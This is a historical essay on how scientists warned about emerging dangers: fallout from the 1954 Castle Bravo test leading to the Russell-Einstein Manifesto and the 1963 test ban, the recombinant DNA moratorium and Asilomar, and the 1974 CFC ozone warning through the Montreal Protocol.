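On 1 March 1954, in a test called Castle Bravo, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb on a reef at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Its designers expected a yield equivalent to 6 million tons of TNT, but it reached 15 million, about 1,000 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The usual explanation is that they had treated lithium-7, the more common of the two kinds of lithium in the fuel, as inert, when it added greatly to the explosion. The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) notes that the full account is still classified.

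Because the bomb exploded at ground level, the fireball sucked up pulverised coral, which fell back as radioactive ash. The government blamed a shift in the wind, but a later official study found that the ash had fallen nearby because of the nature of the explosion. The task force also had some warning about the wind. *The Bravo Accident* records that by midnight before the test the weather outlook had worsened to "unfavorable", and that the task force ordered its ships 50 miles further out to sea. The fallout reached 239 Marshall Islanders, 28 American servicemen and the 23 crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*.

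The boat was 14 miles outside the official danger area, which the navy had drawn to keep spies out, not to protect health. The crew later turned out to have received about 290 roentgens of radiation, when the limit for the commission's staff was 3.9. One of them, Aikichi Kuboyama, died in September of a liver ailment that the radiation may have aggravated. The islanders of Rongelap were also badly affected, and the Americans took two days to evacuate them.

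The public learned of the accident through the fishermen. American officials controlled the islands and tried to restrict information about the test, but the *Lucky Dragon* sailed home to a country with no atomic secrecy laws. When it reached port on 14 March, Japanese doctors and scientists examined the crew and the ash, and newspapers printed the results. American specialists offered to help treat the crew, but refused for security reasons to say what the ash contained.

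The Bravo test did harm and also drew attention to nuclear testing, and others responded before scientists did. Jawaharlal Nehru, India's prime minister, called for a "standstill agreement" on tests that spring. On 20 April the Marshall Islanders petitioned the United Nations to stop testing in their islands. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff quickly rejected a moratorium because they thought the United States was ahead and the Soviets would use a halt to catch up.

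### What the ash revealed

On 13 April the BBC broadcast a programme about the hydrogen bomb. Joseph Rotblat, who had left Los Alamos in 1944 and turned to medical physics, explained how the bomb worked. As he recalls in *Bertrand Russell and the Pugwash Movement* (1998), he gave the official account, in which a small fission bomb supplies the heat that makes light atoms fuse. Because fusion leaves little lasting radioactivity, his explanation implied that a hydrogen bomb could be 1,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb and produce hardly more fallout.

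In August, at a conference in Belgium, Rotblat met Yasushi Nishiwaki, a Japanese scientist who had measured the radioactivity on the *Lucky Dragon*. Osaka groups opposed to the hydrogen bomb had helped pay for Nishiwaki's journey, according to the programme of a congress on the history of science (iCHSTM, 2013). Nishiwaki gave Rotblat his data, which showed far more radioactivity than the official design could have produced.

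The samples also contained uranium-237, which the Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *Documents and photos tell how Japanese physicist conveyed information* identifies as the basis for Rotblat's next conclusion. Uranium-237 forms when a very fast neutron knocks another neutron out of an atom of ordinary uranium. Fusion releases neutrons that fast, so the bomb must have had ordinary uranium around its fusion fuel. Ordinary uranium cannot sustain a chain reaction, but fast neutrons from fusion can split it, and Rotblat concluded that this happened in a third stage of the bomb. That stage added to the blast and increased the radioactivity by nearly the same factor of 1,000.

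Rotblat did not publish at once. In an interview kept by the National Security Archive, he said he decided to publish because of an Atomic Energy Commission statement that fallout gave people no more radiation than a chest X-ray. He knew how much radiation that was, and the comparison alarmed him. His paper appeared in March 1955, five months after he had reached his conclusion and despite a British government attempt to stop it.

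### The Russell-Einstein Manifesto and Pugwash

Rotblat had met the philosopher Bertrand Russell at the BBC and kept him informed of his findings. On 23 December 1954 Russell gave a radio talk, "Man's Peril", about what a war with hydrogen bombs would do. An estimated seven million people heard it, and several prominent scientists wrote to him. Nickerson (2013) shows in *Taking a Stand* that one of them, the German physicist Max Born, proposed in January 1955 that Nobel laureates sign a joint statement. Born had never worked on nuclear weapons, but wrote that he felt responsible for what physics had "collectively done". Russell then approached Einstein, who signed the statement a few days before he died in April.

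Russell released the statement in London on 9 July 1955. Eleven people had agreed to sign it, including Joliot, Linus Pauling and Born, but Russell forgot to include Born's name and had to issue a correction. He wanted a politically balanced list, but the Soviet and Chinese scientists he invited did not sign. Niels Bohr and Otto Hahn, a co-discoverer of fission, also declined. Hahn and Born had prepared a similar appeal, the Mainau Declaration, which a group of Nobel laureates issued six days later.

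The Russell-Einstein Manifesto was only partly a warning by scientists about their own field. Rotblat was the only signatory who had worked on the wartime bomb project, which is why Russell asked him to chair the press conference and handle technical questions. The signatories cited the Japanese fishermen exposed to fallout from the Bravo test as a warning of what fallout could do in a war. Their stated reason for the appeal was that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race, and they called on governments to renounce war altogether.

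Bravo was still the trigger, through a chain of events that took sixteen months. The test led to the BBC programme, and Nishiwaki's data led Rotblat to the conclusion that so disturbed Russell. Some joint statement might have appeared without Bravo, since Russell had predicted the hydrogen bomb in 1945, and Rotblat and Rabinowitch had begun planning an East-West conference soon after Stalin died in March 1953. But Russell wrote to Einstein that the hydrogen bomb "at the moment occupies the centre of attention", though germ warfare might soon be as dangerous (quoted in Sundaram 2023, *Existential Risk and Science Governance*).

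The manifesto called for a conference of scientists. The organisers planned to meet in New Delhi but cancelled because of the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising. In July 1957, 22 scientists from ten countries, including the Soviet Union and China, met instead in the Canadian village of Pugwash, where the businessman Cyrus Eaton had offered to host them. About 70% were physicists. Rotblat had thought the meeting would probably break up in disagreement, but the participants agreed on most of the agenda and decided to keep meeting. The Pugwash conferences became a regular private channel between Soviet and Western scientists.

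### The Göttingen declaration

A government plan to equip West Germany's armed forces with nuclear weapons prompted eighteen of the country's nuclear scientists, including Hahn, Born and Werner Heisenberg, to oppose it publicly on 12 April 1957. Earlier that month, Chancellor Konrad Adenauer had described tactical nuclear weapons as little more than a development of artillery. The scientists replied that each such weapon could do as much damage as the Hiroshima bomb, and that none of them would take part in making, testing or using one.

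Some of the group had raised the matter privately with the defence minister the previous autumn, so they were already worried when Adenauer's remark prompted them to go public. As in October 1945, officials were about to act and the scientists thought they could still affect the outcome. They could also refuse to help, and West Germany could hardly have built a bomb without people like them. It never did, though its allies would probably have prevented it anyway. The scientists did not get everything they wanted, because in 1958 parliament voted to equip the army to use American warheads under American control.

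### Pauling's petition

Most of the earlier appeals had been about war, but Linus Pauling's "Appeal by American Scientists", written in May 1957, called for an international agreement to stop nuclear tests. More than 2,000 people replied in support within ten days, according to the National Library of Medicine, and Pauling released the appeal on 3 June. President Eisenhower complained of "scientists that seem to be out of their own field of competence".

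That was partly fair if he meant military policy, but Pauling's argument was mainly about biology. One of the main concerns was strontium-90, a fission product that drifts around the world and falls with the rain. Cows eat it with grass, and because it behaves chemically like calcium, children who drink the milk build it into their bones. There it gives off radiation for decades and can cause bone cancer or leukaemia. Radiation can also damage the cells that produce eggs and sperm, and so harm people not yet born. Pauling wrote in the petition that every test "spreads an added burden of radioactive elements over every part of the world", as quoted in Ynetnews' *The scientist who tried to save the world*.

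Pauling then opened the appeal to scientists abroad, and in January 1958 he presented it to the United Nations on behalf of himself and "9234 Other Scientists", as a typescript at Oregon State University puts it. Of these signatories, 2,875 were American and 3,769 came from socialist countries, where signing against American tests carried less risk and may have meant less. The total later passed 11,000. Most signatories had no part in building bombs, so the appeal was a mass statement by scientists but hardly a warning about their own field.

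No single event triggered the petition the way Bravo led to the manifesto. Tests had continued for three years after Bravo, and fallout had kept accumulating. Not everyone signed because of fallout. The biologist Kenneth Thimann saw a test ban as a step towards disarmament. He told Harvard's student newspaper that "a beginning has to be made somewhere", and that tests were a good place to start because anyone could see if a country broke the agreement (*University Professors Sign Petition Seeking End*, 1958).

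### How dangerous was fallout?

In November 1958, Pauling estimated that each year of testing would eventually kill about 15,000 people then alive, through leukaemia, bone cancer and other diseases. He added that each test of a large bomb would "sacrifice the lives of 15,000 unborn children". Suffolk University's *Dr. Linus Pauling, November 16, 1958* (2009) reproduces both figures.

Edward Teller was the best-known scientist to oppose the appeals. In *Our Nuclear Future* (1958), he and the physicist Albert Latter argued that worldwide fallout was about as dangerous as being an ounce overweight or smoking one cigarette every two months. People already received much more radiation from rocks and cosmic rays, and more still if they lived at high altitude. Teller also said that nobody had shown that such small doses did harm. He opposed stopping the tests because he thought more of them would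 produce cleaner weapons, which would kill fewer bystanders in a war. In June 1957, three weeks after Pauling released his appeal, Teller and Lawrence made that case to Eisenhower in person.

The two sides disagreed less about the size of the risk than their language suggests. The world had about 2.9 billion people in 1958, so 15,000 deaths would be a risk of roughly 1 in 190,000 per person. Teller could call that risk trivial for any one person while Pauling described it as thousands of deaths. The scientists at the first Pugwash conference gave both kinds of figure, estimating that six years of tests would raise the rate of leukaemia and bone cancer by about 1%, or some 100,000 extra cases over thirty years. They cautioned that the true number might be several times larger or smaller.

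Scientists disagreed about whether small doses of radiation do any harm. Pauling assumed that harm is proportional to dose, however small the dose, so a tiny dose to billions of people would still cause some cancers. Nobody could check this by counting cases, because the extra cancers would be too few to detect among millions of others. Most radiation protection agencies have since adopted the same assumption as a cautious working rule, but this doesn't prove it. Pauling stated his figures with more confidence than the evidence justified.

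His side had a better answer to the comparison with cigarettes. Smokers choose to smoke, but no child in Norway or Japan had agreed to drink strontium-90 for the sake of American or Soviet weapons. But Teller's case for clean bombs exposed a weakness in relying so heavily on fallout. If governments could test without producing it, the health argument would no longer apply, and the arms race could go on.

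### The 1963 test ban

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in August 1963. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground. Rotblat believed that his paper had made people worry about fallout, and that this worry led to mass protests that eventually pushed governments to act. The National Library of Medicine similarly describes the two superpowers as "bowing to increased pressure". However, Rotblat was not a neutral judge of his own paper's influence, and the treaty came eight years after it.

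The case that scientists' appeals influenced policy is strongest for the 1950s. The three nuclear powers stopped testing in late 1958, less than a year after Pauling took his petition to the United Nations and four years before the Cuban missile crisis. But the petition was one source of pressure among many. Nehru had been asking for a halt since 1954, and large protest groups had formed in Britain and the United States, partly because of scientists' warnings about fallout. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 despite the appeals and marches, and that October it exploded the largest bomb ever tested.

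The Cuban crisis of October 1962 explains the timing of the treaty better. It brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war, and afterwards both leaders wanted an agreement that would show they could work together. They first sought a ban on all tests. At a Pugwash meeting in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists had suggested sealed automatic stations to detect underground explosions, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took up the idea in December. But the governments could not agree on how many inspections to allow, so they settled for banning the tests that each could detect from outside the other's territory.

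Those tests also spread the most fallout, so the terms of the treaty alone don't show which concern mattered more. Fear of fallout clearly helped win support for the treaty. In a televised address on 26 July 1963, President Kennedy spoke of children with leukaemia and bone cancer, and conceded that their number might seem small beside natural hazards. "It is not a statistical issue," he said, much as Pauling's side had been telling Teller for five years. The scientists had supplied the public argument for a ban and helped create the demand for it, but it took the Cuban missile crisis to get the governments to sign.

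The treaty ended most of the harm that had alarmed the public but did little about the arms race. Testing moved underground, where the United States carried out roughly twice as many tests as it had before 1963.

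## A feasible experiment: recombinant DNA, 1971 to 1976

In July 1974 eleven American molecular biologists published a letter asking colleagues worldwide to stop certain experiments that joined DNA from different species. They acknowledged that no such experiment had hurt anyone. The moratorium lasted until February 1975, when a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on safety rules. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued official guidelines based on those rules. The alarm had begun in 1971, over one experiment that a laboratory at Stanford University was planning.

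### Berg's plan and Pollack's telephone call

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, wanted to know how genes work in mammals. He planned to use SV40, a monkey virus, to carry bacterial genes into mammalian cells. His graduate student Janet Mertz planned to do the reverse and put SV40 DNA into the bacterium *E. coli*. The bacteria would copy the viral DNA each time they divided, giving the laboratory a large supply to study.

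SV40 causes tumours in hamsters, and *E. coli* lives in the human gut. A bacterium carrying the virus's genes might therefore spread them from person to person. Nobody knew whether SV40 caused cancer in humans, although people had already been exposed to it through early polio vaccine, which manufacturers grew in monkey kidney cells that often contained the virus.

In June 1971 Mertz took a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York to learn how to grow animal cells. When she described her plan, the instructor, Robert Pollack, was horrified, and on 28 June he telephoned Berg. Pollack later called the state of such research a "pre-Hiroshima condition", according to Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*. (Donald Fredrickson ran the NIH when it issued the guidelines, so he isn't a detached observer.)

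That month Pollack and a colleague, Joseph Sambrook, also drafted a letter to *Nature* and *Science*. They wrote that putting human genes or human viruses into bacteria carried "immense" dangers, and that if an experiment was dangerous and unnecessary, "we just ought not to do it". They never sent the letter. *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?* (Pollack and Cobb, 2022) explains that Pollack and Sambrook feared retaliation from their director, James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure. If they had sent it, the first statement would have come two years earlier, before anybody had joined DNA from unrelated species.

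Berg at first dismissed Pollack's worries but then began asking other people, according to *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025). At a summer school in Sicily, about 80 people argued over his plans until midnight. Berg wanted to discuss health hazards, but the young Europeans were more worried about engineering human beings. He also visited virologists at the NIH, in a building dedicated to scientists who had died of infections caught in their research. Some of the people he consulted thought there was a line he shouldn't cross until biologists knew more.

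By the end of 1971 Berg had postponed putting SV40 genes into *E. coli*. His group did join SV40 DNA to bacterial DNA in a test tube, which nobody had done before with such unrelated species, but didn't put the result into a living cell. Mertz gave up the project too. According to *An Absolute Good?* (2025), a history of the affair in Distillations magazine, she later said she didn't want to be the person who "created a monster that killed a million people".

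Berg then organised a conference on the hazards of tumour viruses, which about 100 scientists attended at Asilomar in January 1973. They found no evidence that any known virus had caused cancer in humans, and the published proceedings don't mention recombinant DNA. Berg also had his own staff tested for antibodies to SV40. All of them had been exposed, but none reported an illness, according to Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*.

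### A method for many laboratories

Berg's group had needed several enzymes that were difficult to work with to join two pieces of DNA. A much easier method appeared in 1972. It used EcoRI, an enzyme that a student had isolated in Herbert Boyer's laboratory in San Francisco. EcoRI cuts DNA wherever it meets a particular short sequence. Mertz found that each cut leaves a short single strand at the end, and that these "sticky ends" fit those of any other DNA cut by the same enzyme, whatever species it comes from. A second enzyme then seals the join. In June 1972 Mertz used this method to link SV40 to bacterial DNA, and she destroyed the product instead of putting it into *E. coli*.

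Boyer and Stanley Cohen, a geneticist at Stanford, found a way to make such hybrids multiply. They used a *plasmid*, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy when they divide and can often pass to one another. They opened a plasmid with EcoRI, spliced in another piece of DNA and put the enlarged ring into *E. coli*. By March 1973 they had combined two plasmids, each of which made bacteria resistant to a different antibiotic, and the bacteria were copying the combined plasmid.

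Boyer reported this in June at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, a small annual meeting in New Hampshire, although he had reportedly promised Cohen not to. Someone in the audience called out, "Now we can combine any DNA." Late that afternoon Ed Ziff and a colleague named Sedat, both researchers from Cambridge, England, asked chairs Maxine Singer of the NIH and Dieter Söll of Yale to make time to discuss the hazards. The next morning, after about half an hour of discussion, a majority of those still at the meeting voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences and also agreed to publish the letter.

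In their letter, Singer and Soll (1973) asked the academy to set up a committee and, if necessary, recommend guidelines, but they didn't ask anyone to stop work. The wording became more cautious during drafting. In an early version they wrote that certain hybrid molecules "are potentially hazardous", but *Science* printed "may prove hazardous" that September. Ziff also stressed in public that the risks were still hypothetical (The Spectator, 1973).

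Boyer's talk clearly triggered the vote, which came less than a day later. Earlier events support this. In September 1972, about 50 molecular biologists at a workshop in Basel spent an evening discussing the uses and possible hazards of joining DNA with enzymes, but they issued no warning. Mertz published the sticky-end method that November, and again no letter followed. The new fact in June 1973 was that a spliced molecule could multiply inside a living bacterium. Singer's role as chair probably also mattered, since she already took a strong interest in research ethics and had no doubt that the meeting should discuss the matter.

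### The moratorium

At Singer's suggestion, the academy asked Berg to lead its study. While he was organising it, John Morrow, a student in his laboratory, worked with Boyer and Cohen without telling him. By October 1973 they had put a frog gene into *E. coli*. The bacteria copied the gene and transcribed it into RNA, the intermediate molecule from which cells normally make proteins. Animal genes could therefore be active in bacteria, and perhaps dangerous genes could be too. Yi regards this experiment as the catalyst for the moratorium.

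Berg also kept getting calls from scientists who wanted the materials. Many described "some kind of horror experiment", he said, and when he asked about the risks, they hadn't thought about them. Some were planning the kind of tumour virus experiment he had given up, according to Time's *Doomsday*. Berg said the Cohen-Boyer method "made it possible for anybody to do anything".

These calls explain why a private warning was no longer enough. In 1971 Pollack could phone the head of the one laboratory he knew was preparing the experiment, but by 1974 Berg could not hope to find and persuade everyone who might try it.

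On 17 April 1974 Berg met six colleagues, including Watson and the virologist David Baltimore, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). One of them, Norton Zinder, said that if they "had any guts at all" they would tell people not to do these experiments. Four more scientists, including Boyer and Cohen, signed the resulting letter. Cohen had learned that no plasmid specialist was at the meeting, feared that the restrictions would fall unfairly on his field, and threatened to write his own letter. His signature is therefore weak evidence that he was alarmed.

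Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists to defer two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria antibiotic resistance, or an ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The second would join DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA. Researchers could still put ordinary animal genes into bacteria, but not "lightly". Berg and colleagues wrote that *E. coli* can exchange genes with bacteria that cause disease, so a new piece of DNA might spread unpredictably. They called this a "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and noted that several groups were already planning to use the method.

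The letter also asked the NIH for guidelines and called for an international meeting early in 1975. These requests led to Asilomar and the 1976 guidelines, so neither needs a separate trigger to explain it.

*The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) reports that some scientists grumbled but everyone observed the moratorium. It was meant to be short and applied to a few experiments in a small field, and research funders could help enforce it. The French government's research agency, for instance, applied it when reviewing grants that summer. Influenza researchers agreed to a similar pause in 2012.

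### Asilomar and the guidelines

The second Asilomar conference opened on 24 February 1975. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, records 155 participants, including 21 journalists. Baltimore warned the participants that if they couldn't agree, there was nobody else to turn to.

Agreement was difficult because nobody could measure the risks, and the most informative experiments were the ones in dispute. Each group of specialists also suspected the others of wanting to restrict its work. Watson, who had signed the letter, now called for ending the moratorium without the detailed restrictions that one working group had proposed. Singer immediately asked him what had changed in six months.

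Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, promoted an idea that offered a way forward. Laboratories already relied on *physical containment*, such as special facilities and procedures that keep microbes from escaping. Brenner wanted to add *biological containment*, which meant using bacteria, viruses and plasmids too weak to survive outside the laboratory, so that an escape would matter much less. Some participants stayed up that night designing a safer virus for carrying genes.

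On the third evening, a panel of lawyers explained that scientists might be liable if their experiments injured someone, and that the Secretary of Labor might have authority over their laboratories. Berg later said that the lawyers "put the fear of God into the audience". The organisers worked most of the night on a statement that sorted experiments by estimated danger and required stricter containment for the riskier ones. The next morning, the participants voted overwhelmingly to resume research with safeguards. Four or five people opposed the final statement, including Watson, Cohen and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg. Cohen protested that he had not seen the final wording.

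An NIH advisory committee adopted the statement the next day as interim rules for laboratories with federal funding. The NIH issued its full guidelines on 23 June 1976. That evening the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a rowdy hearing on whether to let Harvard build a laboratory for the work. The council then voted for a three-month moratorium of its own and later passed the first city law on recombinant DNA. By 1978 members of Congress had introduced sixteen bills to regulate the research, but none of the feared harms had appeared and the pressure for a law faded. The NIH relaxed its guidelines at the end of that year, and in 1980 it moved nearly all experiments to the lowest level of concern.

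### Were there other triggers?

Growing feasibility fits the timing of the public warnings best, but several older concerns influenced who spoke and what they feared.

Worry about laboratory viruses is the strongest alternative explanation, but it fits only some of the evidence. It explains why Pollack reacted so sharply to SV40 and why Berg's first conference was about tumour viruses. However, virologists had known since the early 1960s that SV40 caused tumours in hamsters and had contaminated vaccines. Andrew Lewis, an NIH virologist, recalled feeling less worried about laboratory viruses after the 1973 conference, months before the vote in New Hampshire. Half of the later moratorium concerned antibiotic resistance and toxins, which had nothing to do with cancer.

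The atomic bomb gave biologists a ready comparison, and Berg studied Einstein's 1939 letter to Roosevelt when he was looking for a precedent. But scientists had been thinking about the bomb for almost thirty years, so it cannot explain why they acted in 1973 and 1974 rather than earlier.

Vietnam-era activism had more direct influence, particularly on Mertz. As a student at MIT she had taken a class with the biologist Ethan Signer, who taught that genetic engineering could have military and eugenic uses. In 1969 two Harvard scientists, Jonathan Beckwith and James Shapiro, had isolated a single gene and used the occasion to warn the public about such uses. Mertz recalled that she "pretty much held the radical point of view" that scientists shouldn't develop genetic engineering at all. The public was uneasy too. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* describes how the press was already commonly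 discussing "genetic engineering" by the early 1970s, often in dystopian terms. But the Singer-Söll and Berg letters left out these social concerns and discussed only accidental infection. Activism made some biologists more inclined to worry, but it didn't determine what they argued or when they did so.

The threat of legislation was real. In November 1972 the Congressional Research Service (1972) sent a House subcommittee a review of genetic engineering that cited "widespread concern" in Congress and among the public. But fear of Congress could equally have kept scientists quiet. Philip Abelson, the editor of *Science*, worried that the debate itself would alarm people and lead to harmful restrictions. Fear of outside control most clearly affected scientists at Asilomar, where the lawyers' talk helped push participants into agreement. There is little sign that it influenced the vote of June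 1973, which people took within a day of hearing a scientific result.

### The critics and the organisers' replies

The conference's critics complained first that it exaggerated the danger. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics, said that hardly anyone there had handled dangerous germs and called them "a bunch of innocents abroad". He and a colleague presented evidence that K-12, the strain of *E. coli* most laboratories used, was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. In 1977 another conference concluded that there was no serious risk of turning K-12 into a dangerous germ. Watson, who had called himself a "jackass" for signing the 1974 letter, dismissed the moratorium as "a silly emotional response".

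Baltimore's answer is that "ignorance led to fear", because nobody knew what would stop recombinant DNA from causing harm. Fredrickson likewise argues that Asilomar should be judged by what people knew in 1975. This is a good defence of the moratorium, which delayed a few experiments by about seven months while scientists looked at the evidence, but a weaker one of keeping strict rules until the end of 1978. The lack of accidents in those years proves little, since the precautions might have prevented them. The record after 1980 is better evidence. Laboratories did far more of this work under much looser rules and the feared epidemics still didn't occur, so this case has no lead time between warning and harm to measure.

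A second complaint concerns the agenda. In his opening speech Baltimore excluded biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people. He called recombinant DNA possibly "the most potent technology for biological warfare", but said the meeting was not designed to deal with that. One working group thought military use might be the greatest hazard of all and wanted the conference to call for a treaty against it. Baltimore explained that the organisers left this out because the participants were split over whether it was a practical matter or a philosophical one about freedom of inquiry. The conference accepted Berg's compromise that some experiments should not be done with any containment then available.

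Cobb regards the omission as one of the meeting's most serious. He regrets the absence of Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist who had helped to persuade President Nixon to give up biological weapons. The Soviet Union had already started FERMENT, a secret programme to make weapons with recombinant DNA. The organisers could reasonably say that governments were handling the matter, since the Biological Weapons Convention came into effect on 26 March 1975 (Imperiale and Casadevall, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, 2025). But the Soviet programme continued in spite of the treaty, so a paragraph from Asilomar would probably not have stopped it either, though it might have alerted other biologists to the danger.

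Critics also objected that scientists were deciding on the public's behalf. Science for the People, a group of activist scientists that included Beckwith, sent the conference an open letter asking it to extend the moratorium until the public had a say. Brenner said that most participants "just read and threw away" the letter. The planners considered inviting Signer, but he wanted to discuss eugenics and who controls research, and they never invited him. Berg reportedly invited Beckwith, who didn't come. Another member of the group, Jonathan King, thought that a lone critic among 150 scientists would be walking into "a set-up". Alexander Capron, one of the lawyers, told the participants that weighing risks against benefits was "a social decision" they were not competent to make.

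The organisers replied in their report that they had limited attendance to get the "most frank and searching analysis" of the risks. They had a point, since scientists are more willing to admit ignorance among colleagues. But journalists were in the room, so the meeting was hardly private, and its narrow membership left the scientists badly prepared for the public argument that followed. The Cambridge council did involve outsiders. Its review board, which included a nun and an engineer, heard more than 100 hours of testimony and recommended rules close to the NIH's.

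Commercial interests make self-regulation look worse. In November 1974, during the moratorium, Stanford applied for a patent on gene splicing on behalf of Cohen and Boyer, both of whom had signed the letter. Berg knew about the application before Asilomar and worried that publicity would derail the safety discussions. Cohen said he would not profit personally. In 1976 Boyer co-founded Genentech to commercialize the technique, and scientists at his university later broke the safety rules in the race to clone the gene for insulin, according to Yi. Still, a financial interest in recombinant DNA would have encouraged scientists to play down its risks, so it doesn't explain why they called for a moratorium.

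### Regrets and reassessments

Berg spent much of the late 1970s fighting the laws his warning had helped provoke. In 1977 he told a senator that the experience had become "nightmarish and disastrous". Asked on television whether he would do it again, he said it had been right at the time but he didn't know what he would answer now. He grew prouder of Asilomar as he got older. "We bungled things," he said. "But we built some sort of edifice." Baltimore thinks things "would have been a lot worse" without the warning.

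Historians writing for the fiftieth anniversary in 2025 have mostly moved away from the familiar story of responsible scientists who paused just in time. Cobb points out that most molecular biologists took no part in the debate, and that critics, whose view soon became important in public, were absent. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* traces European discussion of the risks back to the summer school in Sicily, two years before the Gordon Conference. Luis Campos, who organised an anniversary summit at Asilomar, values the episode mainly as a record of experts who disagreed and changed their minds before the science was settled, and he sees a similar uncertainty about AI.

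Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, examines the local rules that followed Cambridge's example in the Boston area. Berg had travelled the country arguing against such rules because he feared they would cripple research. Scheffler finds that the rules made it possible for commercial biotechnology to operate in the area, which now has the densest cluster of biotechnology companies in the world.

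## Slowly gathering measurements: ozone and climate

In 1965 scientists warned the US president that burning coal, oil and gas might change the climate, and in 1974 two chemists warned that the gas in spray cans would thin the ozone layer. Neither warning was about the scientists' own field, because other people's products caused the danger and banning them would not have stopped the scientists' experiments. That should have made it easier to speak, but when a gas builds up by a fraction of a percent each year, there is never an obvious time to do so.

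### The ozone prediction of 1974

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. They are non-toxic, do not burn and react with almost nothing. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock measured traces of them in the air and worked out that nearly all the CFCs ever released were still there. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California at Irvine, asked what would eventually happen to them.

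They could find nothing in the lower atmosphere that would remove the gases. The molecules barely dissolve in water, so rain doesn't wash them out, and sunlight near the ground doesn't break them. Over decades they drift up into the stratosphere, where harsher ultraviolet light splits off a chlorine atom. That atom attacks ozone, a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule, in two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

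ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine comes out unchanged, so a single atom can destroy many ozone molecules. Ozone absorbs most of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages crops. Molina and Rowland calculated that even if production stopped growing, the amount of CFCs in the air would rise to 10 to 30 times its level at the time. They also pointed out that the gases take years to reach the ozone layer, so any observed damage would probably keep getting worse for some time. Waiting for proof would therefore make the eventual loss larger.

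Their own calculation prompted the two chemists to warn the public before anyone had measured any loss of ozone. In the year they published it, they held a press conference with an environmental group to call for a ban on CFC sprays, and warned that losing 10% of the ozone could cause 80,000 extra skin cancers a year in the United States. Andersen, Sherman and colleagues (2018), in *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*, note that other papers cited the work 67 times in 1975 alone, but that few scientists supported the warning in public.

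DuPont, the largest producer, promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports that the company meanwhile asked the government to wait two or three years, and said that CFC-related industries employed more than 200,000 Americans. One trade magazine suggested that Molina and Rowland were Soviet agents, and companies tried to blacklist academics who argued for controls. So the warning could hurt the scientists' careers, even though it did not threaten their own experiments.

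American consumers moved faster than regulators. In 1975 the maker of Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using CFCs in sprays, other companies followed, and in 1978 the government banned CFCs in all non-essential sprays. Then the issue faded. By 1983 the National Academy of Sciences had cut its estimate of eventual ozone loss from as much as 16% a few years earlier to between 2 and 4%. DuPont ended its research on CFC substitutes.

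### The ozone hole and the Montreal Protocol

In May 1985 three scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over their station at Halley Bay now fell every spring to about 40% below its 1960s level. *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction* (Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin, 1985) pointed out that recent models had predicted only small changes for at least another decade. The losses were so large that the group had at first hesitated to publish. Japanese scientists had reported low readings the year before without recognising their importance.

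In *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, Benedick (2005), the chief American negotiator of the ozone treaty, repeats a popular story that satellites had also detected the hole but their software discarded the readings as errors. RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists, calls the episode mainly a failure of communication between separate groups of researchers.

The hole also showed how little warning measurements of ozone alone can give. Chlorine over Antarctica had roughly tripled, from a natural level of 0.6 parts per billion to about 2, without any visible effect on the ozone. Beyond that level, the spring ozone collapsed.

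In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Commission signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve CFC production by the end of the century. It is disputed how much of this was due to the prediction and how much to the hole. Benedick stresses the prediction. He says that at the time of the negotiations, thirty years of measurements had shown no meaningful ozone loss outside the polar regions, and most scientists regarded the hole as an anomaly that might have natural causes. Governments had also agreed on the Vienna Convention, a framework for the later treaty, in March 1985, before the hole was known, although it only committed them to general cooperation and mentioned CFCs in an annex.

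Maxwell and Briscoe think the ozone hole mattered more. They call it "a political trigger even if it was not a scientific one", because the image of a hole caught the public's attention in a way that a downward trend could not. They also stress DuPont's change of position. In June 1986 two of its scientists ran existing models with the latest growth in CFC production and found that this growth would cause significant ozone loss. The company endorsed international limits that September. It also had a commercial motive, since it expected to sell the substitutes for five to ten times the price of the old gases.

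These accounts are compatible. The hole got people to listen again, and negotiators based their scientific case for limits on the models. Benedick had reason to present his own treaty as an act of foresight, but he is right that governments acted before anyone had proved that CFCs caused the hole.

According to UKRI's *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole*, the consultancy Deloitte estimated in 2015 that the protocol would have come five to ten years later without the British discovery. That delay seems too long. RealClimate argues that NASA, the Japanese or researchers at the South Pole would soon have reported the hole, with a similar effect on the talks.

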